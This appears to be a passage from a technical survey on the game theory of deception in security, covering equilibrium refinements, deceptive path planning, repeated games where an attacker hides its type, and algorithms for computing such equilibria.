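The seller's best test passes every good product and half of the bad ones. The buyer then believes that a product that passes is good with probability 2/3, just enough to make buying worthwhile, so the seller sells 75% of the time. But there is also a weak equilibrium in which the seller chooses a perfectly accurate test and sells only 50% of the time. If the seller switched to the more lenient test and the product passed, the buyer would be certain it was bad. The buyer would be treating the choice of test as evidence about the product's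 quality, even though the seller doesn't know the quality.

A similar change to the probing game helps compare the rules. Suppose the attacker is a serious threat only if the machine it probes holds valuable data, which has probability 1/5, and neither side knows whether it does. The payoffs are otherwise the same. If the defender ignores the attacker, the attacker expects 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 from probing. A probe cannot be evidence about the machine, because the attacker doesn't know what the machine holds. In a weak equilibrium, however, the defender may still treat a probe as a sign that the machine is valuable and lock down, so the attacker doesn't probe.

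Kreps and Wilson require beliefs to be the limit of beliefs that Bayes' rule could produce. If players sometimes make mistakes, or "tremble", so that every action has a positive probability, then play can reach every position and Bayes' rule determines every belief. An assessment (σ, μ) is consistent if some sequence of strategies with such trembles approaches σ while the resulting beliefs approach μ. A sequential equilibrium is an assessment that is both consistent and sequentially rational.

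If the attacker knows its type, the two types can tremble, or probe by mistake, at different rates. Suppose serious attackers do so with probability 4ε and casual ones with probability ε. After a probe, the defender believes the attacker is serious with probability 0.2 × 4ε / (0.2 × 4ε + 0.8 × ε) = 1/2, however small ε is. This belief justifies a lockdown, so the equilibrium in which nobody probes is sequential. If the attacker doesn't know what the machine holds, it must tremble at the same rate in both cases. The defender's belief then stays at 1/5, so the defender ignores the probe and the equilibrium disappears.

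**Fudenberg and Tirole.** Fudenberg and Tirole (1991), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium and Sequential Equilibrium*, avoid trembles and state conditions on the beliefs directly. Watson summarises them as follows:

- beliefs about a player's type change only in response to that player's own actions
- players update by Bayes' rule from one stage to the next wherever they can, even after a surprise
- beliefs about different players' types remain independent

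If we treat the machine's contents as the type of a third player who never moves, the attacker's probe cannot change the defender's belief about those contents. These conditions therefore give the same answers as trembles in both versions of the game. But they apply only to finite games in which types are independent and players see one another's actions after each stage.

In *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I*, Bonanno (2010) defines perfect Bayesian equilibrium for every finite game, using a ranking of histories by plausibility. An action that the strategies use with positive probability leaves a history as plausible as it was, and any other action makes it less plausible. At each information set, the player gives positive probability only to the most plausible histories, and to all of them. Bayes' rule must also hold among equally plausible histories.

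In one of Bonanno's examples, player 1 can end the game or choose a or b. After b, player 2 chooses d or e. Player 3 then moves without knowing whether the history is a, b then d, or b then e. In the strategies considered, player 1 ends the game and player 2 would choose d if it got the chance. If player 3 has to move, it must not believe that player 2 chose e, because b then e requires two departures from these strategies and b then d requires only one. This restriction rules out a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which player 3 deters player 1 with an action that makes sense only after e.

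The ranking is less strict about surprises that contain a single departure. In the probing game, a probe of a valuable machine may rank above a probe of a worthless one, even if the attacker cannot tell them apart. Bonanno's definition therefore allows the equilibrium in which nobody probes in both versions:

| Rule | Attacker knows its type | Nobody knows what the machine holds |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule only at positions that play reaches | allows it | allows it |
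| Bonanno | allows it | allows it |
| Fudenberg and Tirole | allows it | rules it out |
| Kreps and Wilson | allows it | rules it out |

None of the rules in the table settles the version in which the attacker knows its type. They mainly stop players from drawing conclusions that the game's structure doesn't support. To know whether a serious attacker is more likely to make an unexpected probe, a defender needs evidence about attackers.

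Manea finds no single clear definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium in the literature and therefore prefers sequential equilibrium. Every finite game has a sequential equilibrium, and every sequential equilibrium is also a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in Bonanno's sense. Watson replies, in effect, that few researchers use sequential equilibrium in practice. Constructing the trembles is cumbersome, and the standard definition does not cover games with infinitely many actions, such as choosing any price. Watson proposes a condition called plain consistency, under which a surprise about one matter does not change a player's beliefs about an independent matter. This condition rules out the strange equilibrium in the product-testing example.

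Sequential equilibrium also requires all players to explain a surprise in the same way. Critics ask why they should agree about something that was not supposed to happen. Manea answers that equilibrium analysis already assumes players agree about one another's strategies. Kohlberg and Mertens raised another objection, that splitting one choice into two apparently equivalent steps can change which equilibria are sequential.

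How easily a computer program can check a definition also matters. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) chose Bonanno's definition for their algorithm in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, partly because trembles are hard to verify.

### Hiding a destination

An attacker who has to travel to its target can reveal information with each move. *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) models an attacker who moves through a road network towards one of two goals. The attacker's type is its true goal. After each move, the defender assigns the resources that became available during it to one of the goals and cannot reassign them later. The attacker wants as few resources as possible at its true goal when it arrives, and the defender wants as many as possible, so the game is zero-sum.

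If the defender knew the goal, it would send all its resources there. The attacker would take the shortest route, and the amount of resources at the goal would equal the length of that route. When the goal is private, the attacker may prefer a longer route that keeps the defender uncertain about the goal.

A small example shows how much deception is worthwhile. The attacker is heading for a bank with probability 0.6 and a warehouse with probability 0.4. A direct road to the bank takes 3 hours. Another road reaches a junction after 2 hours, and from there the bank is 2 hours away and the warehouse is 1 hour away. The defender receives one unit of resources per hour of travel and sees which road the attacker takes.

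An attacker heading for the warehouse must go through the junction. If one heading for the bank always takes the direct road, it gives both types away, and the defender has 3 units at the true goal. If it always goes through the junction, the defender still thinks the bank is more likely and assigns the first 2 units there. The bank ends up with 4 units and the warehouse with 1, for an average of 2.8. The attacker does best by mixing:

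- If its goal is the bank, it goes through the junction with probability 2/3 and takes the direct road otherwise.
- An attacker on the road to the junction is then equally likely to have either goal, because 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4.
- The defender is willing to choose at random, and assigns the first 2 units to each goal with probability 1/2.

The bank now receives 3 units on average and the warehouse 2, so the overall average is 2.6. The mixing has the same purpose as the casual attacker's mixing in the probing game, which kept the defender's belief at the point where the defender was indifferent.

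Rostobaya and colleagues prove that a similar pair of strategies is an equilibrium on any network in which the attacker can reach both goals from every point. The defender keeps track of the shortest distance to the likelier goal that the attacker has reached so far. Suppose a move of length w reduces this record from c to c′. The defender then assigns the new resources to the likelier goal with probability

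(c − c′) / w

and to the other goal otherwise. On the road to the junction, the distance to the bank falls from 3 to 2 in 2 hours, which gives the probability of 1/2.

With this rule, an attacker heading for the likelier goal meets the same expected total of resources on every route that ends there without passing through the other goal. This total equals the attacker's starting distance, so a detour neither helps nor hurts it. The attacker can therefore mix between these routes in whatever way makes the defender's rule a best response.

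An attacker heading for the less likely goal follows a single route, the best one against this rule. The route can have three phases:

1. At first, each step also brings the attacker closer to the likelier goal, and the defender assigns everything there. Both types follow this route, so the defender's belief stays at the prior.
2. The defender then starts to assign some resources to the less likely goal. An attacker heading for the likelier goal leaves the route at the start of this phase just often enough to bring the belief to 1/2.
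3. In the last phase, only an attacker heading for the less likely goal is still on the route. The defender knows this and assigns everything there.

Some routes lack one or two of the phases. The bank example has only the second and third. If the more likely goal has prior probability b₁ and the other has b₂, an attacker heading for the more likely goal stays on the shared route through the second phase with probability b₂/b₁.

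This is an equilibrium in the weak sense, because the defender's beliefs about unexpected routes are unspecified. That matters less here than in the probing game, because the defender's rule covers every possible route and guarantees the equilibrium value whatever the attacker does.

Earlier methods for deceptive movement optimised only the attacker's path, looking for one that would mislead an observer assumed to expect short routes. An "ambiguous" path keeps the two goals looking equally likely for as long as possible, while an "exaggerated" path heads for the wrong goal first. In tests against the equilibrium defender, the equilibrium route did best, followed by the ambiguous path and then the exaggerated one.

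Rostobaya and colleagues also tested a defender who forms its beliefs in the one-sided way and assigns everything to the goal that seems more likely. On a 10 × 10 grid with obstacles, the likelier goal had a prior of 0.6 and was 15 steps away:

| Defender | Resources if the goal is the likelier one | Resources if it is the other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 15 | 6 | 11.4 |
| One-sided | 8.33 | 15 | 11.0 |

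The averages differ by only 0.4, but the attacker used its equilibrium strategy against both defenders. An attacker who knew the one-sided rule could choose a route to exploit it, so this gap is a lower limit on what the defender using that rule risks.

They then generated 200 random 20 × 20 grids for each of several obstacle densities between 0% and 40%, and measured how far the defender's resources fell short of what it would have had if it had known the goal. Without obstacles, the one-sided defender did exactly as well as the equilibrium one. More obstacles reduced the average shortfall but made it vary more. The attacker can hide its goal for longer when obstacles keep the routes to the two goals together than when they separate the routes early.

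The method relies on features that many security problems lack. There are only two goals, only the attacker has private information, and the defender's choices cannot block or slow the attacker. The last feature lets the defender send each batch of resources to whichever goal currently seems more likely, without planning ahead.

### Intruders who pose as ordinary users

In other games, both sides have private information. An advanced persistent threat is an intruder who chooses a specific target and remains in its computer systems for a long time, disguised as a legitimate user. *Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception* (Huang and Zhu, 2018) begins with a single decision. A user may ask for greater access to a system, and the defender can permit or restrict it. Access for a legitimate user benefits both sides, while access for an attacker harms the defender. If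 both types always ask and all the gains and losses are the same size, the defender should permit access when the probability that the user is an attacker is below 1/2.

*A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) extends this to an intrusion with several stages. The intruder might get in through a phishing email, gain greater access and then tamper with physical equipment. The defender also has a private type, either sophisticated or primitive. A sophisticated defender detects attacks better, and an attacker may be bolder if it thinks the defender is primitive. Each side has a policy for every stage and type, and updates its belief about the other's type as the game proceeds. The equilibrium is hard to compute because the beliefs at each stage depend on the policies at earlier stages, while the best policies depend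 on what will happen later.

Their case study uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant. They conclude that defending only at the final stage is usually too late, because a well-prepared attacker already has the advantage by then. A defender who learns from what it observes makes a stealthy attacker more cautious, which reduces the damage even before the defender has identified any attacker. A primitive defender can also gain by posing as a sophisticated one, since uncertainty about the defender makes attacks less likely to succeed. But precautions and deception can hinder legitimate users, so the defender has to weigh security against the harm to those users.

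## Repeated attacks: how much private information the attacker uses

When an attacker strikes the same defender many times and acts on what it knows, its choices gradually reveal its type and the defender adapts. To hide its type, the attacker has to pass up some of its best attacks. A one-time attacker doesn't face this tradeoff. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out how to balance using and hiding private information in zero-sum games. Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, trace their theory to reports written for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968.

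### One matrix, many rounds

In Aumann and Maschler's game, each type of attacker has its own payoff matrix. Chance draws the type from the prior, only the attacker learns it, and the same matrix then applies in every round. Each round, the two sides choose at the same time and then see each other's choices. The defender doesn't see what it lost, since that could reveal the type. For example, a government may not find out for years which of its stolen files mattered. Both sides care about their average payoff over a very long series of rounds.

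Suppose there are two sites, and only one of them holds anything the attacker wants. Both types are equally likely. The attacker's payoffs, which are also the defender's losses, are:

| | Guard at site 2 | Guard at site 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wants site 1, strikes site 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wants site 1, strikes site 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wants site 2, strikes site 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wants site 2, strikes site 2 | 0 | 1 |

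In a single round, the attacker should strike the site it wants. The defender can't tell which site that is, so the attacker's expected payoff is 1/2. But if the attacker does this in the first of many rounds, the defender learns its type and guards that site in every later round. The attacker then gets nothing more, so its average payoff falls towards 0 as the number of rounds grows.

The attacker could instead ignore what it knows and strike each site with probability 1/2 in every round. Half of its strikes are then wasted on a site it doesn't want, but the defender never learns anything, and the attacker's expected payoff stays at 1/4 per round.

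### The long-run value

Let p be the probability that the attacker wants site 1, and let u(p) be the value of a single round in which the attacker ignores its information. The two sides then play the average of the payoff matrices, weighted by the prior. In this example, a strike on an unguarded site 1 is worth p on average, and a strike on an unguarded site 2 is worth 1 − p. The attacker strikes site 1 with probability 1 − p, which gives u(p) = p(1 − p).

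The function cav u, the "concavification" of u, is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. On a graph, it is the shape of a string stretched tightly over the curve of u, bridging every dip. Aumann and Maschler proved that the value of the long game is cav u(p). More precisely, as Renault (2018) explains in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, for any small error, each side has a strategy that guarantees it an average payoff of cav u(p), to within that error, in every game that is long enough.

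The curve p(1 − p) is concave, so cav u = u. At even odds the long-run value is 1/4, and it is optimal for the attacker to hide its type completely.

Replacing the 1s with −1s reverses the advice. Suppose each attacker has one site where the guard would recognise it. If it strikes that site while the guard is there, it loses 1 and the defender gains 1. Every other outcome is worth 0. An attacker who ignored its information would get u(p) = −p(1 − p), or −1/4 at even odds. This function is convex and equals 0 at p = 0 and p = 1, so cav u = 0 everywhere. The attacker gets that 0 by always striking the other site. Its first strike reveals its type, but the defender can't gain from knowing it.

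### Revealing part of the truth

Sometimes the best policy lies between these extremes. In another of Renault's examples, put here in terms of burglars, the attacker is equally likely to be an insider or an outsider and strikes by day or at night. The defender can screen insiders, screen outsiders or run a general patrol. Screening stops one type completely but lets the other gain 4. The timing of the strike matters only if there is a general patrol:

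| | Outsiders screened | Insiders screened | Patrol, strike by day | Patrol, strike at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 4 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Outsider | 0 | 4 | −2 | 2 |

The attacker gets 0 if it reveals its type, because the defender then screens for that type. It also gets 0 if it reveals nothing, because the defender's average loss from a general patrol is 0 when both types are equally likely. The attacker does better by choosing at random, with probabilities that depend on its type. An insider chooses day with probability 3/4 and night with probability 1/4, an outsider does the reverse, and each then keeps to its choice in every round.

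After seeing a daytime strike, the defender believes with probability 3/4 that it faces an insider. Its expected loss is then 1/4 × 4 = 1 if it screens insiders, 3/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 2 = 1 if it runs a general patrol, and 3 if it screens outsiders. A night strike gives the same losses with insiders and outsiders swapped, so the attacker gets 1 per round either way. In the theorem's terms, u is 0 at a belief of 1/2 but 1 at beliefs of 1/4 and 3/4, and the lottery moves the defender's belief from 1/2 to one of those two values.

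An attacker can do this for any set of beliefs whose average is the prior. If the beliefs p₁, p₂, … have weights λ₁, λ₂, … and Σ λₛpₛ = p, an attacker of type k sends signal s with probability

λₛ × pₛ(k) / p(k)

where p(k) is the prior probability of type k and pₛ(k) its probability under belief pₛ. By Bayes' rule, the defender then holds belief pₛ with probability λₛ. Afterwards, the attacker ignores its information and gets u(pₛ) per round. The best such split gives exactly cav u(p), so the attacker can always guarantee that much. The signal can be its action in the first round, or in the first few rounds if it needs more signals than it has actions.

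The same construction solves a much-studied one-shot problem in which an informed party commits to a way of releasing information. Shaiderman (2025), in *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value*, gives the example of a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge to convict. The informed party's best payoff is again the concavification of its payoff as a function of belief.

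### Why the attacker can't get more

The other half of the proof relies on a limit to how much the defender's belief can move. Before each round, the belief the defender expects to hold afterwards equals its current belief. (If it expected to become more confident that the attacker wants site 1, it should be more confident already.) The expected squared changes in the belief, summed over all T rounds, therefore equal the expected value of p_T² − p², where p_T is the final belief. This is at most p(1 − p), however many rounds there are. At even odds, the limit is 1/4, and revealing the type completely in one round reaches it, since the belief then moves by 1/2.

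Suppose that in every round the defender chooses its best defence for the average of the matrices, weighted by its current belief. The argument then has three steps:

1. If the attacker's action doesn't depend on its type, it gets at most u at the current belief. The beliefs average out to the prior, so these payoffs average at most cav u(p).
2. To get more in some round, the attacker must let its action depend on its type, which moves the belief. The extra gain is at most M times the expected change in the belief (summed over the types), where M is the largest payoff in the matrices, ignoring signs.
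3. Because the squared changes have a fixed limit, the average change per round shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

With two types, the value v_T(p) of the game with T rounds therefore satisfies

cav u(p) ≤ v_T(p) ≤ cav u(p) + 2M√(p(1 − p)) / √T

In the example where the attacker should hide its type, these limits are 0.25 and 0.35 for 100 rounds, and 0.25 and 0.26 for 10,000 rounds.

*On the relation between finitely and infinitely repeated games with incomplete information* shows that no faster rate holds for every game. Renault describes a game in which cav u is 0 and the attacker's average payoff at even odds is still about 0.4/√T over a large number of rounds T. This average approaches 0 as T grows, but the attacker's total payoff keeps growing, to about 4 after 100 rounds and 40 after 10,000.

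### A defence that doesn't need the attacker's policy

The defender in this proof must know the attacker's policy to update its belief. In practice the defender won't know it, but another strategy gives the same long-run guarantee without that knowledge. The method comes from David Blackwell's work on games whose payoffs are lists of numbers, and Elon Kohlberg showed in 1975 that it is optimal here.

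The defender keeps a tally for each type the attacker might be, showing what it would have lost per round, on average, against that type. In the first example, one tally is for an attacker who wants site 1 and the other is for an attacker who wants site 2. The defender tries to keep both at or below 1/4. When only one is above 1/4, it guards that site. When both are, it guards each site with probability proportional to the excess over 1/4. For instance, if the tallies are 0.30 for site 1 and 0.27 for site 2, the excesses are 0.05 and 0.02, so the defender guards site 1 with probability 5/7. Any excess is expected to shrink at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, whatever the attacker does.

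The prior affects only the targets, which come from the line that touches cav u at p. If the attacker wants site 1 with probability 0.8, the target is 0.04 for the type that wants site 1 and 0.64 for the other, and their average weighted by the prior is 0.16.

### Deception over a few rounds

When the number of rounds is small and known, the attacker can hide its type at first and use its information at the end. In the first example, hiding until the last of T rounds gives the attacker an average payoff of 1/4 + 1/(4T) per round. This is the best it can do for one, two or three rounds, where the average is 0.5, 0.375 and 0.333 respectively.

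A similar pattern appears in games that run continuously. Milzman and Maity (2026), in *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, show that in an equilibrium of their model, the player with private information first conceals its type and then reveals it. Finding an equilibrium therefore means choosing when to reveal the type. In a pursuit game where each side's advantage changes over time, they find cases where the best time is partway through the game.

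People find it difficult to hide what they know. Jacquemet and Koessler tested the first example in a laboratory, with payoffs ten times as large and between one and five rounds. Informed players failed to ignore their information completely when they should have, although they used it very accurately in another game where revealing it was best. An earlier two-round experiment by Nick Feltovich had also found that informed players used their information too much. This overuse raised the possibility that people would do better without the information. With five rounds, someone who always acts on the information should get an average payoff of only 1 against a defender who responds well, compared with 2.5 for someone who has none.

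Information never made players worse off on average, and its value fell as the number of rounds grew, as the theory predicts. The working paper reports that the value matched the theoretical figure in most instances. The abstract of the published version, *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, makes a weaker claim, that the value does not always match but the qualitative predictions hold.

*Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studies attackers who mislead a defender over two or three rounds. The defender spreads a limited number of guards over several targets, and the attacker strikes one target per round. Each type of attacker has its own rewards and penalties, while the defender's payoffs depend only on the target and whether it was guarded, so the game isn't zero-sum. After each round, each side sees what the other did, and the defender updates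 its beliefs. Each side maximises its total payoff over all rounds, and the solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that there is always an equilibrium in which both sides respond only to the attacker's past actions, the only actions that carry information about its type. With five targets and one guard, this reduces the number of possible histories that a third-round strategy has to cover from 625 to 25. Even so, their program for finding an equilibrium took more than 24 minutes for three rounds and five targets.

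They count an attack as a lie if the target isn't the attacker's best choice for that round alone. In randomly generated games with two types, an attacker's tendency to lie in equilibrium varied as follows:

- It was highest when the prior probability of its true type was neither very low nor very high, because a defender who is almost certain is hard to mislead.
- It rose with the number of targets, which gives the attacker more ways to mislead and more to gain from doing so.
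- It fell as the number of guards approached the number of targets. A defender who can guard everything has no use for information about the attacker.
- With three rounds instead of two, the attacker lied somewhat more often in the first, because it had longer to profit from the lie.

An attacker that lied in the first of three rounds often lied again in the second. An attacker that was honest in the first round was very unlikely to lie in the second if its true type was the one the defender already expected.

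Nguyen and colleagues averaged the results of 220 three-round games with five targets. A defender who updated its beliefs as if every attack were honest lost much more to a deceptive attacker than to an honest one. Most of this extra loss disappeared when the defender allowed for deception. The games were small and had random payoffs, so they give little idea of how large the effect would be in a real campaign.

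Deception may also depend on whether the attacker can see the defence before it strikes. With two targets, two attacker types and one guard, Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the defender announces its probabilities of guarding each target at the start of each round, there is an equilibrium in which the attacker never lies. The proof assumes that the defender doesn't choose at random which probabilities to announce. By contrast, the attackers studied by Gan and colleagues gained by imitating another type, but their defender treated the apparent type as the real one.

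### Other payoffs, signals and types

Aumann and Maschler's theorem assumes that payoffs are zero-sum, that the defender knows the possible matrices and their probabilities, that both sides see each other's actions, and that the attacker's type never changes.

A repeated game with one informed player has an equilibrium even when payoffs are not zero-sum. Sylvain Sorin proved this for two types in 1983, and Simon and colleagues proved it for any finite number in 1995. In the equilibria they constructed, the informed player sends one signal about its type, and both players then follow an agreed sequence of actions, with a punishment for departing from it. If the defender's payoffs don't depend on the attacker's type, as in the games of Nguyen and colleagues, Jonathan Shalev showed that every equilibrium payoff of the infinitely repeated game can also arise from an equilibrium in which the attacker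 reveals its type completely. This result requires infinite repetition and doesn't carry over to two or three rounds.

The theorem also applies to long-run average payoffs. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, 2025) keeps the zero-sum assumption but allows any payoff that no finite number of rounds can affect, such as one that depends on how often an attack succeeds in the long run. The most the attacker can guarantee is still cav u(p), and revealing information once, at the start, is enough to guarantee it. But the defender may have no single strategy that holds every attacker to that amount, so the game may have no value.

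A defender who doesn't know the possible matrices can't keep the tallies described above. If it knows its own loss from each outcome, it can use a "no-regret" strategy, which in the long run does as well as the best fixed action chosen in hindsight. This guarantees no more than the cautious maximin payoff. The attacker also needs to know what the defender believes. Sorin and Shmuel Zamir found a game in which the defender privately learns which of two priors is correct, and showed that it has no long-run value.

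The upper limit on the attacker's extra gain also rises with the number of types. With n equally likely types, it is M√(n − 1)/√T, so it takes a hundred times as many rounds to fall to the same value with 101 types as with two. With infinitely many types, the long-run behaviour can be anomalous, according to *Repeated games of incomplete information with large sets of states* (2012).

If the defender sees only a signal of what the attacker did, the theorem still holds with a different u. The attacker may now use its information in any way that doesn't affect the defender's signals. In the first example, a defender who never found out where the strikes landed would lose 1/2 per round instead of 1/4. Convergence can also be slower. *The speed of convergence in repeated games with incomplete information* (Mertens, 1998) gives a worst-case error of about (ln T / T)^(1/3).

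When an attacker's type changes over time, what the defender learns about it goes out of date, so the attacker can use more of its private information. Renault proved in 2006 that a long-run value still exists if the type follows a Markov chain, meaning that the chance of each next type depends only on the current one. Suppose the attacker in the first example keeps the same target from one round to the next with probability α. If α = 1/2, past strikes don't help predict the next one, and the attacker gets 1/2 by using its information every time. The value is α/(4α − 1) for α between 1/2 and 2/3, falling to 0.4 at α = 2/3, and it is 1/4 at α = 1. Between 2/3 and 1, the value is hard to calculate. Renault's survey gives a formula only up to about α = 0.719 and leaves the value at α = 0.9 as an open question.

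Shaiderman studied players who give later rounds less weight. If the attacker's type keeps changing, can eventually move from any type to any other, and doesn't follow a fixed cycle, the game's value approaches its long-run limit faster than the known bound for a fixed type.

**A defender with private information.** When both sides have private information, the most the attacker can guarantee itself may be less than the least the defender can hold it to. In an example by Jean-François Mertens and Zamir, these payoffs are −1/4 and 0, so the infinitely repeated game has no value. Games with a fixed number of rounds always have a value, and these values converge as the number of rounds grows. *An LP approach for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Repeated Bayesian Games* (Li, Langbort and Shamma, 2017) uses linear programs to compute both sides' strategies for the fixed-length version.

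## Why equilibria of sequential games are hard to compute, and what algorithms achieve

In a game with several rounds, the attacker's policy has to cover every history it might observe, for every type it might have. Suppose the attacker has three types and four actions, the defender has two actions, and each side sees the other's action after every round. Each round has 4 × 2 = 8 possible outcomes, so over five rounds an attacker of a given type has 1 + 8 + 64 + 512 + 4,096 = 4,681 decision points, or information sets. The three types together have 14,043. A pure policy picks one of four actions at each of them, which gives 4¹⁴⁰⁴³ policies, a number with more than 8,000 digits. Many of these differ only in what the attacker would do after actions that its own policy rules out. Counting each group of such policies as one leaves about 10⁵⁶.

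### Sequences instead of policies

The sequence form, which Bernhard von Stengel published in 1996, removes the need to list policies. A sequence lists the actions a player has taken so far and the information sets where it took them. Its weight is the product of the player's probabilities of choosing those actions.

A player has one sequence for each action at each information set, plus an empty one for the start of the game. The number of sequences is therefore one plus the sum of the numbers of actions at all information sets, while the number of pure strategies is the product of those numbers. *Baseball, An Extensive-Form Game-Theoretic Duel* (2026) makes this comparison and applies the method to a pitcher and a batter. In the five-round example, the attacker has 1 + 4 × 14,043 = 56,173 sequences.

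As *Computing Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Sequential Games* (2019) sets out, a list of weights r describes a valid strategy if it meets three conditions:

- the empty sequence has weight 1
- no weight is negative
- at each information set, the weights of the sequences that continue with each action add up to the weight of the sequence that led there

The probability of action a after sequence q is then r(qa)/r(q). If the player has perfect recall, such weights can represent every behaviour strategy.

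The probability of a particular ending is the product of nature's probability, the attacker's weight and the defender's weight. In the sequence form, the attacker's weight is a single unknown rather than a product of up to five unknown action probabilities. Once one side's weights are fixed, the expected payoff is therefore a weighted sum of the other side's weights, as a linear program requires.

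For a zero-sum game, the defender chooses its own weights and a number v(I) for each of the attacker's information sets:

minimise Σ v(I) over the attacker's first information sets, one for each type
subject to v(I) ≥ g(I, a) + Σ v(J) for every information set I and action a

Here g(I, a) is the attacker's immediate gain from action a, and the second sum covers the information sets J that the attacker may reach next. Both g and v include the probability that nature and the defender bring play to that point, so g depends on the defender's weights. With one round, this is the earlier program for types A and B. The five-round program has 9,363 weights for the defender, 14,043 values v and 56,172 of these inequalities. Its dual gives the attacker's policy.

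A two-round version of the repeated game is small enough to solve by hand. The attacker wants one of two sites and gains 1 each time he strikes it unguarded. He has 1,024 pure policies but only 21 sequences. One optimal defence guards each site with probability 1/2 in the first round, then has a 3/4 chance of guarding whichever site was struck. The sequence "guard site 1, see a strike there, guard it again" therefore has weight 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. Against this defence, the attacker gains 0.75 in total on average.

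The program grows in proportion to the game tree, but the tree grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With ten rounds instead of five, the attacker's policy would need about 1.8 billion weights.

Private action sets add surprisingly little to the size of the policy here if the model lists only the actions each type has. With four actions there are 15 possible action sets, so the three sets of preferences become 45 types. The five-round policy then needs 124,801 weights, a little over twice as many as before, because a type with few actions also has few histories of its own. Harsanyi's reduction, which gives every type all four actions and penalises the use of any it lacks, would need 842,581 weights.

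### Why the last round cannot be solved first

When players can see everything, a program can solve the game one round at a time, working backward from the last, instead of handling the whole tree at once. Private types make this difficult because the value of the last round depends on what the defender believes about the attacker's type. That belief depends on the attacker's policy in earlier rounds, which depends on the value of the last round.

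The difficulty disappears if beliefs don't depend on strategies, for example when the defender learns about the attacker only from an informant and never sees the attacker's actions. In their work on repeated Bayesian games, Li and colleagues cite a backward-induction method for games with this property.

In other games, even knowing the correct belief may not be enough to solve a later round separately. In equilibrium, the attacker in the two-round game ignores its type in the first round, so the defender's belief stays at 1/2. In the second round the attacker strikes the site it wants, and at a belief of 1/2 the defender loses the same amount whichever site it guards. A defender who solved that round separately could therefore guard each site half the time. But an attacker who expected this would strike the site it wants in both rounds and gain 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 instead of 0.75. The defender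 prevents this by guarding the site struck in the first round three quarters of the time in the second. The attacker then gains 0.75 whether it first strikes the site it wants (1/2 + 1/4) or the other one (0 + 3/4).

Li and colleagues show that the defender should instead track its regret for each type the attacker might have, which is the difference between its expected loss so far and the total loss it would expect under its optimal strategy. In the two-round game, that total is 0.75 against either type. After a strike on site 1, the defender has lost 1/2 on average if the attacker wants that site, and nothing if it doesn't. It can therefore lose at most another 0.25 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. Guarding site 1 with probability 3/4 meets both limits exactly.

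The attacker needs only the belief about its own type that its policy has created. If both sides have private types, each keeps a belief about its own type and a regret for each type the other might have. The number of beliefs and regrets doesn't grow with the length of the game, so the players don't have to store a strategy for every history, but they still have to solve a linear program at each step. For games in which later rounds count for less, Li and colleagues give an approximate strategy and a limit on how much worse it can do than the optimal one.

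### When only the attacker has secrets

In a repeated game the attacker's type is fixed, but in many security problems the attacker's private information changes as it moves through a building or takes over more machines. A partially observable stochastic game can model this. The players' actions move the game from one state to another, and a player may see only an imperfect signal of what happened.

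Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, study the case where the attacker sees everything, including the defender's past actions and observations. The defender sees only its own actions and signals such as alarms. Both choose at the same time in each round, and a discount factor γ below 1 reduces the weight of each later round. Suppose the defender holds belief b, takes action d and observes o. Its new belief in state s′ is

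b′(s′) = Σ b(s) × σ(a given s) × T(o, s′ given s, d, a) / P(o given d)

where the sum runs over every state s and attacker action a, and T is the probability of moving to s′ and producing the signal o. The attacker's policy σ appears in the formula, as it does in every update of this kind. But the attacker can work out the defender's belief, and the defender has no secrets for the attacker to wonder about. The regress of beliefs about beliefs stops there, and b can serve as the state of the game.

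An attacker who knows the state picks its best reply in each state, so the loss from any fixed defence is a straight line when plotted against the defender's belief. The defender's smallest possible loss at each belief is given by the lowest of these lines. In the one-round game with types A and B, two lines are enough. Guarding site 1 with probability 0.8 loses 0.8 against A and 1.6 against B, and guarding it with probability 1/3 loses 2.67 against A and 0.67 against B. If P is the probability of A, the defender's loss is the smaller of 1.6 − 0.8P and 0.67 + 2P. The lines cross at P = 1/3, the threshold found earlier.

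Value iteration uses this shape to solve longer games. It starts with a guess about the value at every belief, finds the best play for one round assuming the guess holds afterwards, and uses the resulting values as the next guess. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.95, 45 passes are enough to cut the error to a tenth.

The number of lines can grow too quickly for this to work in practice. Horák and colleagues therefore keep an upper and a lower bound on the value and tighten them only at selected beliefs. Their algorithm simulates play from the initial belief, follows it to the beliefs that contribute most to the remaining gap between the bounds, and updates both bounds there. It stops when the gap at the initial belief is small enough. An attacker could steer play to new beliefs very close to ones already handled, so the algorithm handles a small neighbourhood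 around each belief at once, which leaves finitely many beliefs to visit.

Horák and colleagues solved patrolling, pursuit and search games with up to 4,500 states and 120,000 transitions. They assumed that the attacker sees everything the defender does, which few real attackers can. Because the games are zero-sum, the resulting defence guarantees at least the same result against an attacker who knows less, but it is overly cautious when the attacker is poorly informed.

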